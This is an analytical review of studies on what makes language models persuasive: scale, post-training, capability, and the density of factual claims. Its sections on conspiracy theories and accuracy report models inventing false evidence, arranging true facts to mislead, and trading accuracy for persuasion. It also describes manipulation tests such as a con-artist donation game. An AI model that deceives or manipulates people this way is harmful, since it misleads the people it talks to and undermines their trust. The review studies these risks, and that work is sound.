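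Hackenburg and colleagues base their claim that post-training can matter more than scale on two versions of GPT-4o. They estimate that the frontier models of the time had an average persuasive effect of 10.6 points. From the line fitted to all 17 models, they predict that training with ten times as much compute as those frontier models would add 1.59 points, and a hundred times as much would add 3.19. The newer GPT-4o beat the older one by 3.50 points, more than the predicted gain from a hundredfold increase.

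The 3.50 figure includes conversations in which a reward model picked the most promising of several replies, which widened the gap between the two versions. The fairer comparison uses the models as OpenAI released them, because the projection comes from models without persuasion post-training. A table in the supplement gives that difference as 3.15 points, with an interval from 2.32 to 3.99. This is about the same as the projected gain from a hundredfold increase in compute. With the chat-tuned slope, the projected gain is 3.7 points, somewhat more than the gap. The weaker claim, that the change between versions was worth more than a tenfold increase in compute, holds on either slope.

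The comparison also assumes that OpenAI changed only the post-training between August 2024 and March 2025. The researchers give both versions the same compute estimate, but OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed. Even if the assumption is right, OpenAI may not have trained the model to persuade. Post-training can make a model better at following instructions, recalling facts or explaining things, any of which might have made it more persuasive. The result shows that a model can become considerably more persuasive without becoming larger, but not whether general improvement or something closer to a persuasion reward was responsible.

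Hackenburg and colleagues also doubt that the projected gains will translate directly into influence. It is unclear how long developers can keep increasing compute, there may be a psychological limit to how far people can be persuaded, and few people may want long political discussions with a chatbot unless they are paid.

### Conversation compared with a single message

When participants gave their opinions immediately afterward, a conversation with GPT-4.5 moved them 3.60 points (52%) more than its 200-word message did. For GPT-4o, the advantage was 2.94 points. The published figures for GPT-4o do not quite fit together. Based on the supplement, this may be because the message's 6.1-point effect comes from a table that covers only people who answered again a month later, while the 2.94-point advantage seems to come from a larger group.

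The researchers report that 36% of the effect of the GPT-4o conversations remained after a month, and 42% in a further set of GPT-4o conversations on a wider range of issues. But the effect of the static message lasted at least as well. Among people who answered both times, the conversation's effect fell from 8.80 points to 3.17 and the message's from 6.05 to 3.00, so the conversation's advantage almost disappeared. The estimates after a month are too imprecise to rule out an advantage of a point or two, but the evidence that conversation persuades better is strong only for opinions measured right away.

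Even the immediate advantage may not come from the back-and-forth. A nine-minute conversation contains far more text than a 200-word message and requires far more attention. Isolating the benefit of being able to reply would require comparing the conversation with a static text of similar length.

Nor can the slopes from the two studies show whether size matters more in conversation. The single-message slope, at 2.9 points per tenfold increase in size, is steeper than the chat-tuned slope of 1.83. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that larger models have a greater advantage in writing messages, because the studies differ in too many other ways:

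- *Scale*: one study counts parameters and the other counts FLOPs.
- *People and issues*: one asked Americans about ten issues on which people were known to be persuadable, and the other asked British people about up to 707 positions.
- *Comparison group*: one control group read nothing, and most of the other had a conversation about something else.
- *Models and prompts*: the model families, the amount of fine-tuning and the persuasion instructions were all different.

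Which models count as similar in size depends on whether size is measured by training compute or by parameters. Llama-3-8B and Qwen1.5-32B were trained with almost the same compute, but Qwen1.5-32B has four times as many parameters and was 2.1 points more persuasive in conversation. Llama-3-8B is closer in parameters to Qwen1.5-7B, which was about as persuasive. This fits the earlier finding that parameter count predicts persuasiveness better than the amount of pretraining text. But Llama-3-70B was 1.7 points more persuasive than Qwen1.5-72B, which has about the same number of parameters but was trained on a fifth as much text.

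Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that scale could increase persuasiveness more in conversation than in static messages. Testing this would require a range of models to persuade people on the same issues in both formats, but their experiments include static messages from only two models.

### How the researchers and the UK AI Security Institute describe the result

According to the paper's abstract, the persuasive power of current and near-future AI probably comes more from post-training and prompting than from greater scale. In the discussion, the researchers add that larger models tend to be more persuasive when post-training is the same. Both statements fit the data, but the claim about a hundredfold increase does not.

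The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body where several of the researchers work, presents the chat-tuned and developer post-trained models in turn and concludes: "In both cases, the persuasiveness of conversational AI increases with model scale." This is too strong for the developer post-trained models. Their fitted line rises by 0.32 points per tenfold increase in scale, but the interval extends well below zero.

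The UK AI Security Institute's *How do AI models persuade?*, a blog post published the same day as the *Science* article, is more careful on this point. It claims an advantage for larger models only when post-training is held constant, and calls the gains "modest" beside those from post-training on persuasive conversations. It also repeats the comparison with a hundredfold increase. Whether the gains from scale are modest depends on the size of the increase. The reward model added an average of 2.3 points to the two open models the researchers tested it on, less than the 3.1 points that the line for chat-tuned models predicts for the 51-fold difference in size between them. But using the reward model to choose among a dozen candidate replies takes far less compute than pretraining a model 51 times larger.

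## Whether more capable frontier models persuade better

The sizes of recent commercial models are mostly secret, so researchers have to compare them by general capability instead. Ideally, many models of known capability would try to persuade similar people about the same issues at the same time. Experiments on current models come close to this in places, but most were designed to answer other questions.

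In *Measuring the Persuasiveness of Language Models*, an early comparison published by Anthropic in 2024, Durmus, Lovitt and colleagues asked people how much they agreed with a claim before and after reading an argument for it. Within each class of Claude model, newer generations wrote more persuasive arguments than older ones. Claude 3 Opus, the newest, was about as persuasive as human writers. This trend may not come from capability alone, because successive generations also differ in size, data and post-training. The single-message study found that Claude 3 Opus was not significantly more persuasive than some open models a fraction of its probable size.

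### Seven models on two political issues

Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) conclude in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* that recent gains in general capability "drive a substantial increase" in models' political persuasiveness. They base this on two experiments with a total of 19,145 Americans.

The first experiment, run in August 2025 with 12,988 people, tested Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. The models argued either that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state college tuition or that the federal minimum wage should not rise from $7.25 to $15 an hour. The control group watched an unrelated video or saw a blank page. Some participants in the immigration half watched a 43-second campaign video instead of talking to a model. The second experiment, run in November with 6,157 people, tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3,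 GPT-5 and Grok 4 again. Each model argued against the participant's existing view.

Participants answered on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. Counting each step as 25 points puts the August results on the 0 to 100 scale used in the earlier experiments. On immigration, the persuasive effect was 15.9 points for Claude Sonnet 4, about 14 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, and 12.8 for Grok 4. On the minimum wage, it was 14.5 points for Claude, 13 for GPT-4.1 and Gemini, and 11.5 for Grok. Claude's 3-point lead over Grok is larger than the margin of error of a little over 2 points, but its lead over the other two is not.

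Chen and colleagues mainly report a different measure, the change in the percentage of people who take the model's side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest change in November, at 18.7 percentage points, followed by GPT-5 at 15.6, Gemini 3 at 14.7 and Grok 4 at 11.8.

Grok 4's ranking is hard to reconcile with the idea that general capability determines persuasiveness. Chen and colleagues cite the model as an example of the recent jump in capability. According to xAI, it answered 50.7% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level knowledge and reasoning, about twice as many as OpenAI's o3. The models it was compared with in August included GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before answering, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which Google designed to be fast and cheap. Grok 4 was probably better than either at hard academic questions, but it was less persuasive than both on the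 five-point scale.

The ranking also changes with the instructions, even within one experiment, so a single ranking of persuasiveness leaves out a lot. In November, GPT-5 was the most persuasive model when the researchers just told it to persuade (20.4 percentage points) and the least persuasive when they told it to rely on information (11.0). Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better with the second instruction (20.3) than with the first (17.4). Researchers disagree about why an information prompt helps some models and not others.

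### Comparing one generation with the next

The claim about capability gains concerns change over time, but neither experiment included both an older and a newer model from the same developer. Only Grok 4 was in both experiments, so it can serve as a rough reference point. If xAI did not change the model between August and November, any change in its result must come from the design, the participants or chance. The table shows the change in the percentage of people who took the model's side on the minimum wage.

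| Developer | August 2025 | November 2025 | Change compared with Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4: 15.9 | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 16.7 | +2.8 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1: 11.7 | GPT-5: 14.5 | +4.8 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash: 14.1 | Gemini 3: 13.6 | +1.5 |
| xAI | Grok 4: 12.7 | Grok 4: 10.7 | 0 |

All three developers' newer models did better relative to Grok 4 than their older models had, and the same is true on immigration. This fits the idea that newer models are more persuasive. It is better evidence than Chen and colleagues offer, but it is still weak. Each figure in the last column has a margin of error of up to 5 points, and the three are not independent, since an unlucky result for Grok in November would raise all of them. The models argued only against the increase in August but argued both sides in November, so a model that is unusually good at one side would appear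 to have changed. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 are also different classes of product.

Chen and colleagues infer from comparisons with campaign advertising that models have become more persuasive. In an earlier experiment with a similar setup, their team found no significant difference between Claude 3.5 and a human advertisement. In August 2025, all four models they tested beat the video advertisement on immigration, moving an average of 20.3% of people to their side, compared with 13.5% for the advertisement.

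That inference has a problem on each issue. On immigration, the researchers compared a 43-second video, which has time for roughly a hundred words, with a conversation in which the chatbot typically wrote about 600. The result is useful to a campaign choosing how to spend money, but it does not separate the model's skill from the length and format of the exchange. On the minimum wage, a technical fault left the video blank, so the researchers took their benchmark from the earlier experiment. The video had moved 9.7% of people in that experiment, but the figure fell to 5.9% after the researchers reweighted the sample to resemble the new one, so nearly half of the models' lead on this issue comes from the adjustment. The second experiment, with the newest models, had no human condition.

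In the experiments, several general-purpose models were more persuasive than a short advertisement, and Claude models were the most persuasive on average. It is unclear whether capability explains the ranking, because Anthropic's post-training might produce a more persuasive style for reasons largely unrelated to reasoning or coding.

### Models against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) sets a much stricter human benchmark. Several of its researchers also worked on the 2025 conversation experiments. The study includes 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people, who talked by text to either a model or a human persuader. In the first three experiments, participants rated one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, and the control group chatted with GPT-4o about a neutral topic.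 The researchers told the models to persuade by providing information, the strategy that had worked best in 2025.

The best human persuaders in every group except the random laypeople could win prizes of up to £1,000. To find talented amateurs, the researchers ran a four-round tournament with 1,154 entrants and invited the top tenth. The 56 debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the issues and were paid for an average of eight hours of research each. The 19 canvassers worked for a British fundraising company and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers.

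| Human persuaders | Persuasive effect (points) | Lead of the AI models (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers coached 43 of the debaters in two four-hour sessions, using a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. They improved by about a point, which was not statistically significant. Coaching narrowed the gap from 6.0 points to 4.1 when the researchers estimated the AI's effect separately for each experiment, which is why the fourth row shows a smaller lead. None of the 275 people in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI's average. The closest, a coached debater, was 4 points short. The AI tied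 with the coached debaters only when the researchers limited it to human typing speed and message length.

In a fourth experiment, each participant could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6 or to one of 18 canvassers from a company that had raised money for that charity for seven years. Compared with a neutral conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence.

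Most of the persuasive effect faded. In September 2026, 2,782 participants from the first three experiments rated the same positions again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The AI kept a lead of 1.5 points (interval 0.5 to 2.4). In the donation experiment, the researchers detected no remaining effect from either Claude or the canvassers on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

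These results are strong evidence that general-purpose models can persuade, but much weaker evidence that capability makes them persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues pooled six models for their AI figures: Claude Opus 4.1 and 4.6, GPT-4o, GPT-5.4, Grok 4.20 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They used Claude Opus 4.6 for the donations because it was consistently the best. It is newer and more capable than Claude Opus 4.1, so its lead fits the capability explanation. But with only one or two models from each of four developers, comparing persuasiveness with release dates or a capability index could not separate the effect of a model's capability from that of its developer's habits. Claude models also came first on average in both of Chen and colleagues' experiments, where they had no obvious advantage in capability.

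The overall size of the effect does not suggest a large jump either. In the last of the 2025 experiments, the most persuasive frontier model, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, moved people by 11.8 points. The newer study's average is about a point higher, but differences in design could easily account for that. The 2025 figure averages over eight prompts, some of which worked worse than the information prompt, and covers hundreds of issues, while the newer study used ten issues on which debaters expected to argue well.

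### Beliefs about conspiracy theories

Most of these experiments ask people whether they support a policy. Beliefs about facts might be harder or easier to change, and models might need different abilities to change them. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on such beliefs with 3,996 Americans. Each person named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and rated how likely it was to be true, from 0 to 100. A model then argued either for or against the theory.

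The study had no control group, so its results are changes in belief from before the conversation to after it. The researchers justify this by citing earlier studies with the same setup, in which people who talked to a model about something unrelated barely changed their belief. If the same is true here, the changes are close to persuasive effects as measured elsewhere.

The first experiment used a version of GPT-4o from which the researchers had removed nearly all safeguards. It raised belief by 13.6 points when arguing for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when arguing against, a difference that is not significant. Ordinary GPT-4o did almost the same in the second experiment, raising belief by 11.9 points and lowering it by 12.9, and it tried to promote the theory in 97% of conversations. The truth did have an advantage in producing large shifts. In the first experiment, 16% of the people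 who heard arguments against a theory moved by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for one.

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It still lowered belief by 11.0 points, but raised it by only 4.6. The increase was small partly because the model declined to argue for the theory in about 15% of conversations, and often ended up arguing against it once it presented accurate facts. Even when it did argue for the theory, it raised belief by about a third less than without the rule. The remaining effect came largely from true statements that the model selected or arranged to mislead.

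The fourth experiment compared four newer models, all with permission to invent evidence. The table shows the results when the models were told to promote the theory, with ordinary GPT-4o from the second experiment for reference.

| Model | Change in belief (points) | Conversations in which it tried | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | 97% | 41% |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | 94% | 82% |
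| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | 88% | 89% |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | 21% | 4% |
| GPT-4o (second experiment) | +11.9 | 97% | 23% |

GPT-5.2 argued against the theory in 62.5% of the conversations in which it was told to promote it, and refused outright in another 15.6%. People who talked to it ended up believing the theory less. This result reflects GPT-5.2's willingness to promote the theory, so the experiment could not show whether it would have been the most effective promoter of the four models if it had tried.

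The other three models seem to differ from GPT-4o more than Costello and colleagues imply by describing the effects as broadly similar. Claude Opus 4.6 raised belief by nearly twice as much as GPT-4o, and the intervals around the two estimates are far apart. When arguing against a theory, the three models lowered belief by 17.1 to 25.3 points, compared with 12.9 for GPT-4o. This is the best sign in the study that newer models are better at changing factual beliefs.

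The comparison between GPT-4o and the newer models does not isolate capability, because GPT-4o was tested in a different experiment with different participants, and people in the fourth experiment also wrote a social media post about the theory before the conversation. The newer models also fabricated a much larger share of their evidence when promoting a theory, which might have helped them for reasons unrelated to capability. The three newer models did not rank consistently. Claude was the best at raising belief and the worst at lowering it, and Gemini was the reverse.

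Neither the four experiments nor the policy experiments in this section vary capability while holding other things constant. No study of factual beliefs has a set of models comparable to the ten chat-tuned models in the 2025 conversation experiments. Such a study would be straightforward in principle, since the same open models could argue about conspiracy theories instead of policies.

The researchers also found two results that were less alarming than the average effects on belief. After the conversation, a second model corrected the false claims the first had made to promote the theory, and people then believed the theory less than they had at the start. In the fourth experiment, arguments against a theory changed what people said they would post online far more than arguments for it did.

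### Automated tests and the difference between skill and willingness

Studies with human participants differ in so many ways that their results are hard to combine. In *A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (2025), Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel found that the results of such studies seem to depend on the model, the conversation design and the subject. One way around this is to test many models in the same way, which is affordable if another language model plays the person to be persuaded.

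*LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation* (Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie, October 2026) compares 15 models on nine published persuasion tests. The models range from the small Llama-3.2-3B to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-4.1-mini played the persuadee wherever a test needed one. Each model's capability score is its average on two standard benchmarks, one of knowledge and reasoning and one of following instructions.

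They compared rankings with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 if two rankings are identical, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. With 15 models, chance alone will usually produce a value between −0.52 and 0.52. One test was too unreliable to use, and the table shows how closely the other eight followed capability.

| Test | What the model has to do | Correlation with capability |
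|---|---|---|
| Subjective Opinion | Win support for a claim about a social or political issue | 0.90 |
| Rationale | Justify choosing one of two arguments | 0.65 |
| Reduce Meat | Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite Text | Make a human-written text more persuasive | 0.58 |
| MakeMeSay | Get the other model to say a secret word without noticing | 0.58 |
| Benign Request | Talk a reluctant person into a harmless request | 0.50 |
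| MakeMePay | Play a con artist and obtain a donation | −0.04 |
| False Claim | Convince the other model of a falsehood | −0.57 |

Scores on Subjective Opinion, the test most like the political experiments, follow capability very closely. This supports the view that persuasive skill comes with general capability, at least over a wide range of models. But the range matters, because it includes models with 3 or 7 billion parameters, and most tests rank the smallest models near the bottom. The tests' rankings of the ten models the researchers ran on their own machines were moderately correlated, with an average of 0.35. For the five models they reached through the developers' services, which were the most capable, the average correlation was zero. A measure of persuasiveness that separates weak models from strong ones may therefore be no use for ranking the strongest.

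Five models are too few to give much confidence in that result. The persuadee was also simulated by GPT-4.1-mini, which may respond to arguments differently from people. If it is easy to convince, the best models will all appear equally persuasive.

The correlation for False Claim is negative because the more capable models declined to support the falsehood more often. GPT-5.6 Sol hardly ever refused directly, but in 64% of its paragraphs it corrected the claim it was supposed to defend. When Dementaviciute and colleagues counted only the paragraphs that argued for the falsehood, GPT-5.6 Sol convinced the persuadee 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model, and the ranking followed capability. This is the closest thing to a comparison of capability and factual persuasion, although the persuadee was a language model. The result also suggests that GPT-5.2's failure to promote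 conspiracy theories is poor evidence that it lacked the skill.

The same problem affects tests that developers designed themselves. OpenAI designed MakeMePay and MakeMeSay and included them in its 2024 system card for o1, which describes the safety tests it ran before release. When Dementaviciute and colleagues ran them, Claude Fable 5.1 refused every game of MakeMeSay and nearly every round of MakeMePay. The researchers scored refusals as zero, so one of the most capable models in the study came out near the bottom on both. Developers can avoid this by testing a model before its final safety training, when it is less likely to refuse. Google tested Gemini 3 Pro for harmful manipulation with real people, but it tested only that model, so the results cannot show whether a more capable one would have done better.

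## Why larger models persuade better

The chat-tuned models in the 2025 conversation experiments all received the same generic tuning, so the larger ones must have persuaded better because of something that improves with pretraining. For single messages, the most likely explanation was that larger models complete the task more reliably. But most current models write a usable message nearly every time, so this can't explain why some of them persuade much better than others. For conversations, the leading explanation is that more capable models supply more information. When a person raises an objection, the model can reply within seconds with several relevant facts, and it can do this on every turn.

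### Counting claims

Hackenburg and colleagues tested this idea in the 2025 experiments by measuring information density, the number of fact-checkable claims a persuader makes in a conversation. In the invented example of the car-free city centre, "shop takings rose by 5% after a similar closure" is a fact-checkable claim, and "streets should belong to people" is not. GPT-4o extracted 466,769 such claims from about 91,000 conversations. Two professional fact-checkers also counted the claims in 198 messages, and their counts agreed closely with GPT-4o's (a correlation of 0.87).

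Of the eight prompts in those experiments, the one that told the model to present facts and evidence worked best. It moved people by 10.60 points on average, 27% more than the 8.34 points for the basic prompt, which suggested no strategy. Two strategies supported by earlier persuasion research, appealing to a person's moral values and drawing out their views before arguing, did worse than the basic prompt. The facts-and-evidence prompt also produced the most claims. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation with that prompt, compared with fewer than 10 with the others.

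Comparing the prompts, the researchers estimate that each additional claim goes with an extra 0.30 points of persuasion (interval 0.23 to 0.38). They assigned the prompts at random, so the prompts caused the differences in both claims and opinions. But the claims themselves may not have caused the change in opinions. A prompt that asks for stories changes the tone, structure and kind of argument as well as reducing the number of facts, and any of these could matter. The correlation between claims and persuasion across prompts is also very uncertain, at 0.76 with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99.

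A broader analysis covers every combination of model, prompt, post-training and personalisation in the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues predicted the average number of claims in each of these conditions, then tested how well that prediction alone accounted for differences in persuasion. It explained 44% of the variation that the conditions could explain, and 75% among developer post-trained models. These percentages describe differences between conditions and don't explain why one person changes their mind and another doesn't, which depends on many other factors.

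The number of claims a model makes explains only part of its persuasiveness. Using a reward model to choose replies made the two open models 2.32 points more persuasive but added only 1.15 claims per conversation. At 0.30 points per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points, or 15% of the gain. The reward model must also have selected for something else, such as better claims or better presentation of them.

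Hackenburg and colleagues conclude that scale increased persuasion insofar as it increased information density, but their clearest comparisons are between prompts and between kinds of post-training, rather than between models of different sizes. A more direct test would check whether the advantage of the larger chat-tuned models shrinks after controlling for the number of claims.

### Slowing the AI down

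The 2026 comparison with expert persuaders tested how the amount of information itself affects persuasion. Without limits on length or speed, the AI models replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the elite debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. Hackenburg and colleagues therefore added a condition in which the AI had to write messages of about the debaters' length, each delayed by about 92 seconds.

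Some models overshot the word limit in their prompt and others undershot it, so the researchers reset each model's target every day to bring its average back towards 51 words. For example, if a model had averaged 60 words over the first 40% of its conversations, its target for the rest would have been 45.

The constraint cut the AI's claims from about 37 per conversation to about 12. Its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (interval −1.7 to 1.6). Conversations with the constrained AI lasted as many turns as those with the normal AI, so people quitting sooner does not explain the lost lead.

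Since participants were randomly assigned to the normal or the constrained AI, the constraint caused the loss in persuasion. But it changed the number of words, the number of claims and the waiting time all at once. Participants' ratings of their partner suggest that information mattered most. Ratings of how strong the arguments were and how much people had learned fell by about 12 points out of 100, while ratings of enjoyment and of feeling understood fell by about half as much. In a separate analysis that included both the number of words and the number of claims, the number of claims was more strongly associated with persuasion.

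The number of points each claim adds varies. The constraint removed about 25 claims, which at 0.30 points each would have lowered the AI's persuasive effect by 7.5 points, but the effect fell by only 4.2. A logarithmic relationship, in which each further claim adds less, fits the 2026 data well, explaining 89% of the variation in average persuasive effect across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders.

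Even so, claims from different persuaders were not equally persuasive. Coaching led the debaters to make about 1.6 more claims per conversation, a 54% increase, which implies a total of roughly 4.6. The constrained AI made more than twice as many claims as the coached debaters but was no more persuasive. When Hackenburg and colleagues compared humans and AI at the same number of claims, including the constrained AI, they estimated that humans were 1.4 points more persuasive, though the interval just includes zero (−0.1 to 3.0). They also could not tell why more claims help. Each claim might add a little, a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that convinces a particular person, or people might take the number of arguments as a sign of a strong case.

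The experiment explains the gap between AI and humans better than it explains the gap between small and large models. Small models also write hundreds of words in seconds, so speed can't explain why larger models persuade better. But larger models have more knowledge to use. Among the chat-tuned models in the 2025 experiments, the larger ones made a reliably higher proportion of accurate claims, as one would expect if they had learned more facts in pretraining.

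### The dispute over the information prompt

Chen and colleagues tested the information prompt from the 2025 experiments on their own seven models and found no overall benefit. In August 2025, the prompt brought 19.6% of people over to the model's side on immigration and 13.9% on the minimum wage, compared with 21.0% and 13.3% for a plain instruction to persuade. In November, the plain instruction was again ahead on immigration, and the two were almost level on the minimum wage.

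Those percentages count only people who crossed into agreement with the model. The five-point scale also captures smaller shifts, so it is closer to the 0 to 100 scale used in the earlier experiments. On that measure, the information prompt did better on both issues in both experiments, by 0.1 to 1.6 points out of 100. That is still less than the 2.3 points in the earlier experiments, but the disagreement is smaller than the percentages suggest.

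Most of what remains comes from OpenAI's models. The table shows the August results on the five-point scale, converted to points out of 100.

| Model | Plain instruction | Information prompt | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.0 | 14.9 | +2.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.1 | 16.3 | +2.2 |
| Grok 4 | 11.7 | 12.5 | +0.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.8 | 12.4 | −2.4 |

Each difference has a margin of error of about 2 points. Gemini and Claude gained about as much as expected from the 2025 experiments, and GPT-4.1 lost about as much. GPT-5 lost even more in November on the measure of people crossing over. These losses can't be a general feature of OpenAI's models, because GPT-4.5 and the March 2025 version of GPT-4o gained more from the information prompt than the older GPT-4o did.

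Chen and colleagues had GPT-5 mini compare batches of conversations and suggest what made some more persuasive. They merged its suggestions into ten strategies, and GPT-5.2 rated 4,790 conversations on each from 1 to 5. Use of explicit sources, evidence and numbers had almost no relationship with how far people moved. Each step up in that rating was associated with about 0.2 points more movement out of 100, with an interval that includes zero. Calls to action, such as urging someone to ring their state representative, had the strongest association, at about 9.5 points per step. GPT-5 used these far more under the plain instruction than the other models did, which might be why it was so persuasive under that instruction.

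However, a model is more likely to suggest calling a representative when the person already seems to agree. Agreement may therefore lead to calls to action rather than result from them, and Chen and colleagues warn against reading these associations as causal. The result for evidence may not contradict the 2025 findings, because it uses a different measure. The rating measures how prominently a model cites sources and figures, while information density counts every checkable claim, with or without a source. A model could make twenty plain factual claims and still get a low rating.

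The random comparison of prompts is the stronger counter-evidence. It shows that asking for facts does not reliably make a model more persuasive, and that a model can be very persuasive without that instruction. Writing more is not enough to make a model more persuasive either. In November, GPT-5 typically wrote about 1,100 words per conversation and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 770, but Claude was more persuasive on average.

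### Persuading without working out what people think

Another possible explanation is that more capable models are better at working out what a person believes and wants, and then choosing an argument that fits. Psychologists call the ability to explain and predict behaviour from beliefs and desires theory of mind. In *Large Language Models Persuade Without Planning Theory of Mind*, Moore, Cooper and colleagues (2026) designed a game to test whether OpenAI's o3, a model that reasons at length before answering, persuades in this way.

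In the game, a persuader tries to get a target to choose one of three policy proposals. Each proposal affects three things, such as the safety of AI systems, the speed of their development and public trust in them, so there are nine facts in total. The persuader knows all nine, but the target is missing four. The researchers constructed every game so that two particular facts would win the target over, and two others would send the target to a different proposal. A persuader who simply recites everything therefore loses. If the persuader states $n$ facts at random, possibly repeating some, the probability of winning is

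$$P(n) = \frac{7^n - 2\cdot 6^n + 5^n}{9^n}$$

There are $9^n$ possible sequences of $n$ facts, and $7^n$ of them avoid both harmful facts. Of these, $6^n$ lack one helpful fact, $6^n$ lack the other, and $5^n$ lack both. The formula subtracts the first two counts from $7^n$ and adds back the third, because the sequences that lack both are in each of the first two counts. The probability of including both helpful facts and neither harmful one peaks at 7.5% for six facts and falls to 0.6% for twenty.

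In half of the conditions, the persuader could see what the target knew and valued, and in the other half the persuader had to ask. Moore and colleagues ran the game with three kinds of target: a bot that responded only to relevant facts, people playing a role with assigned values, and people with their own values. The table shows how often each persuader won.

| Target | Target's knowledge and values | o3 | Human persuaders |
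|---|---|---|---|
| Bot | Hidden | 6% | 29% |
| Bot | Visible | 65% | 22% |
| People with assigned values | Hidden | 51% | 34% |
| People with assigned values | Visible | 66% | 35% |
| People with their own values | Hidden | 43% | 37% |
| People with their own values | Visible | 94% | 54% |

Against the bot, o3 did no better than chance when it had to find out what the target knew and wanted. It gave more facts than human persuaders did (5.3 per game versus 2.5) and asked fewer questions. Against people, o3 took much the same approach and did at least as well as the human persuaders. When the people had hidden, assigned values, it asked what they knew or wanted less than once every two games. The researchers calculated that the facts o3 gave these people would have persuaded the bot in only 2% of games, but the people chose its proposal in 51%.

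People were easier to persuade than the bot, partly because they often volunteered what they knew and wanted, so o3 did not need to ask. If two proposals seemed equally good, the bot always kept its original choice, but a person might go along with the persuader. People acting on their own values could also change their minds about what mattered to them. Bad choices did not explain o3's wins, since people in the role-play games almost never ended up with a worse choice than the bot would have made with the same information.

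Moore and colleagues conclude that o3 persuades by disclosing a lot of information, without modelling the mind of the person it is talking to. The evidence for the disclosure is stronger than the evidence for the lack of modelling. They acknowledge that o3 might have failed against the bot because it is poor at planning over several steps, or because the bot gave it so little to work with. Few games with people remained after exclusions, and o3's 94% comes from just 18. They excluded about half of the completed games in the role-play experiment, and more than half in the next one, because the target's first choice did not match the target's stated values.

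The experiments tested only one model of this kind, so they cannot show what changes with size. But they show that a model can persuade ordinary people without being very good at finding out what those people think, so that skill is less likely to explain why larger models persuade better. This fits the 2025 finding that giving a model information about the person added less than half a point.

### The cost in accuracy

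If models persuade by supplying many facts, it matters whether the facts are true. In the 2025 experiments, a version of GPT-4o with web search rated the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100, and its ratings correlated at 0.84 with those of the professional fact-checkers. It rated 81% of claims as more accurate than inaccurate.

The methods that made models more persuasive usually made their claims less accurate. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o used the information prompt, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under the other prompts. That version was much more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but its share of accurate claims was about 12.5 percentage points lower. The information prompt also lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy, from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in the next. Choosing replies with the reward model lowered accuracy by only 2.2 percentage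 points. In the 500 conversations that a statistical model predicted would be the most persuasive, the AI made 22.1 claims on average and 29.7% were inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims and 16.0% overall.

Making things up did not seem to make models more persuasive. Llama-3.1-405B was 0.7 points less persuasive when told to use fabricated information than with the ordinary information prompt, though the difference was not statistically significant. This is a weak test, because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. Also, among conditions with the same total number of claims, those with more inaccurate claims were not significantly more persuasive.

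Inaccuracy is most likely a side effect of trying to say more. A model that has to produce 25 facts about a local planning policy will run out of facts it knows well, and some of the rest will be wrong. Listeners don't seem to penalise inaccuracy. In the 2026 experiments, the share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners thought the persuader had lied or made things up. The total number of claims also predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, which suggests that false claims persuade about as well as true ones.

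This can't be true for every subject, because some positions have few true facts in their favour. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories but remained almost as good at arguing against them.

Greater size does not by itself make a model less accurate. The larger chat-tuned models were more persuasive and more accurate than the smaller ones. Accuracy fell when researchers or developers pushed a model of a given size to be more persuasive, and it varied widely among the large models that developers had post-trained themselves. In the experiment that began in March 2025, more than 30% of GPT-4.5's claims were inaccurate, about the same share as for the much smaller chat-tuned Llama-3.1-8B.

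### Persuasive skills and ordinary skills

Recalling relevant facts, staying on the subject, answering what the other person has just said and putting an argument clearly seem to be the abilities that matter in these experiments. Developers train for all of them when they build a useful assistant. A user who asks for the case for closing the city centre to cars wants roughly the kind of answer described in the information prompt, and explaining to a student why the Roman Republic fell takes the same abilities but involves no persuasion.

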